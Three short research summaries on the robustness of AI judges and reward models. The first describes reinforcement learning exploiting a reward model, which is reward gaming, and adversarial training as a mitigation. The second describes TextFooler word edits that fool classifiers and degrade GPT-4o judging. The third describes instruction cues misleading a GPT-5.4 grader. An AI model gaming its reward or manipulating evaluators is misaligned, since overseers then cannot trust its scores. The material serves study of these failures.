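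Reinforcement learning works like an attack on the reward model, because it trains the chatbot to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the resulting chatbots' answers. When the reward model had medium-strength adversarial training, its chatbot won 46% of comparisons and lost 40% to 43%, depending on the settings. It also drifted less from the original model. The improvement was small, and Gemini may also rely on cues when it judges answers.

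Word edits do much less harm to a model when they were chosen to fool a different one. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used TextFooler to alter long answers to questions so that they would fool a classifier built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. When GPT-4o judged the altered answers, its performance fell by about 3%. The classifier was only about 65% accurate before the attack, so TextFooler may have needed few changes to fool it. An attack aimed at GPT-4o itself could also do more damage.

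For a language model grading answers, the instructions can supply a stronger cue than the text it grades. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers to their paired questions. When its instructions contained only the question, the right answer and the response, it graded every answer correctly. When they also mentioned the hidden requirement in the instructions, even for questions where they had removed it, the model marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong.
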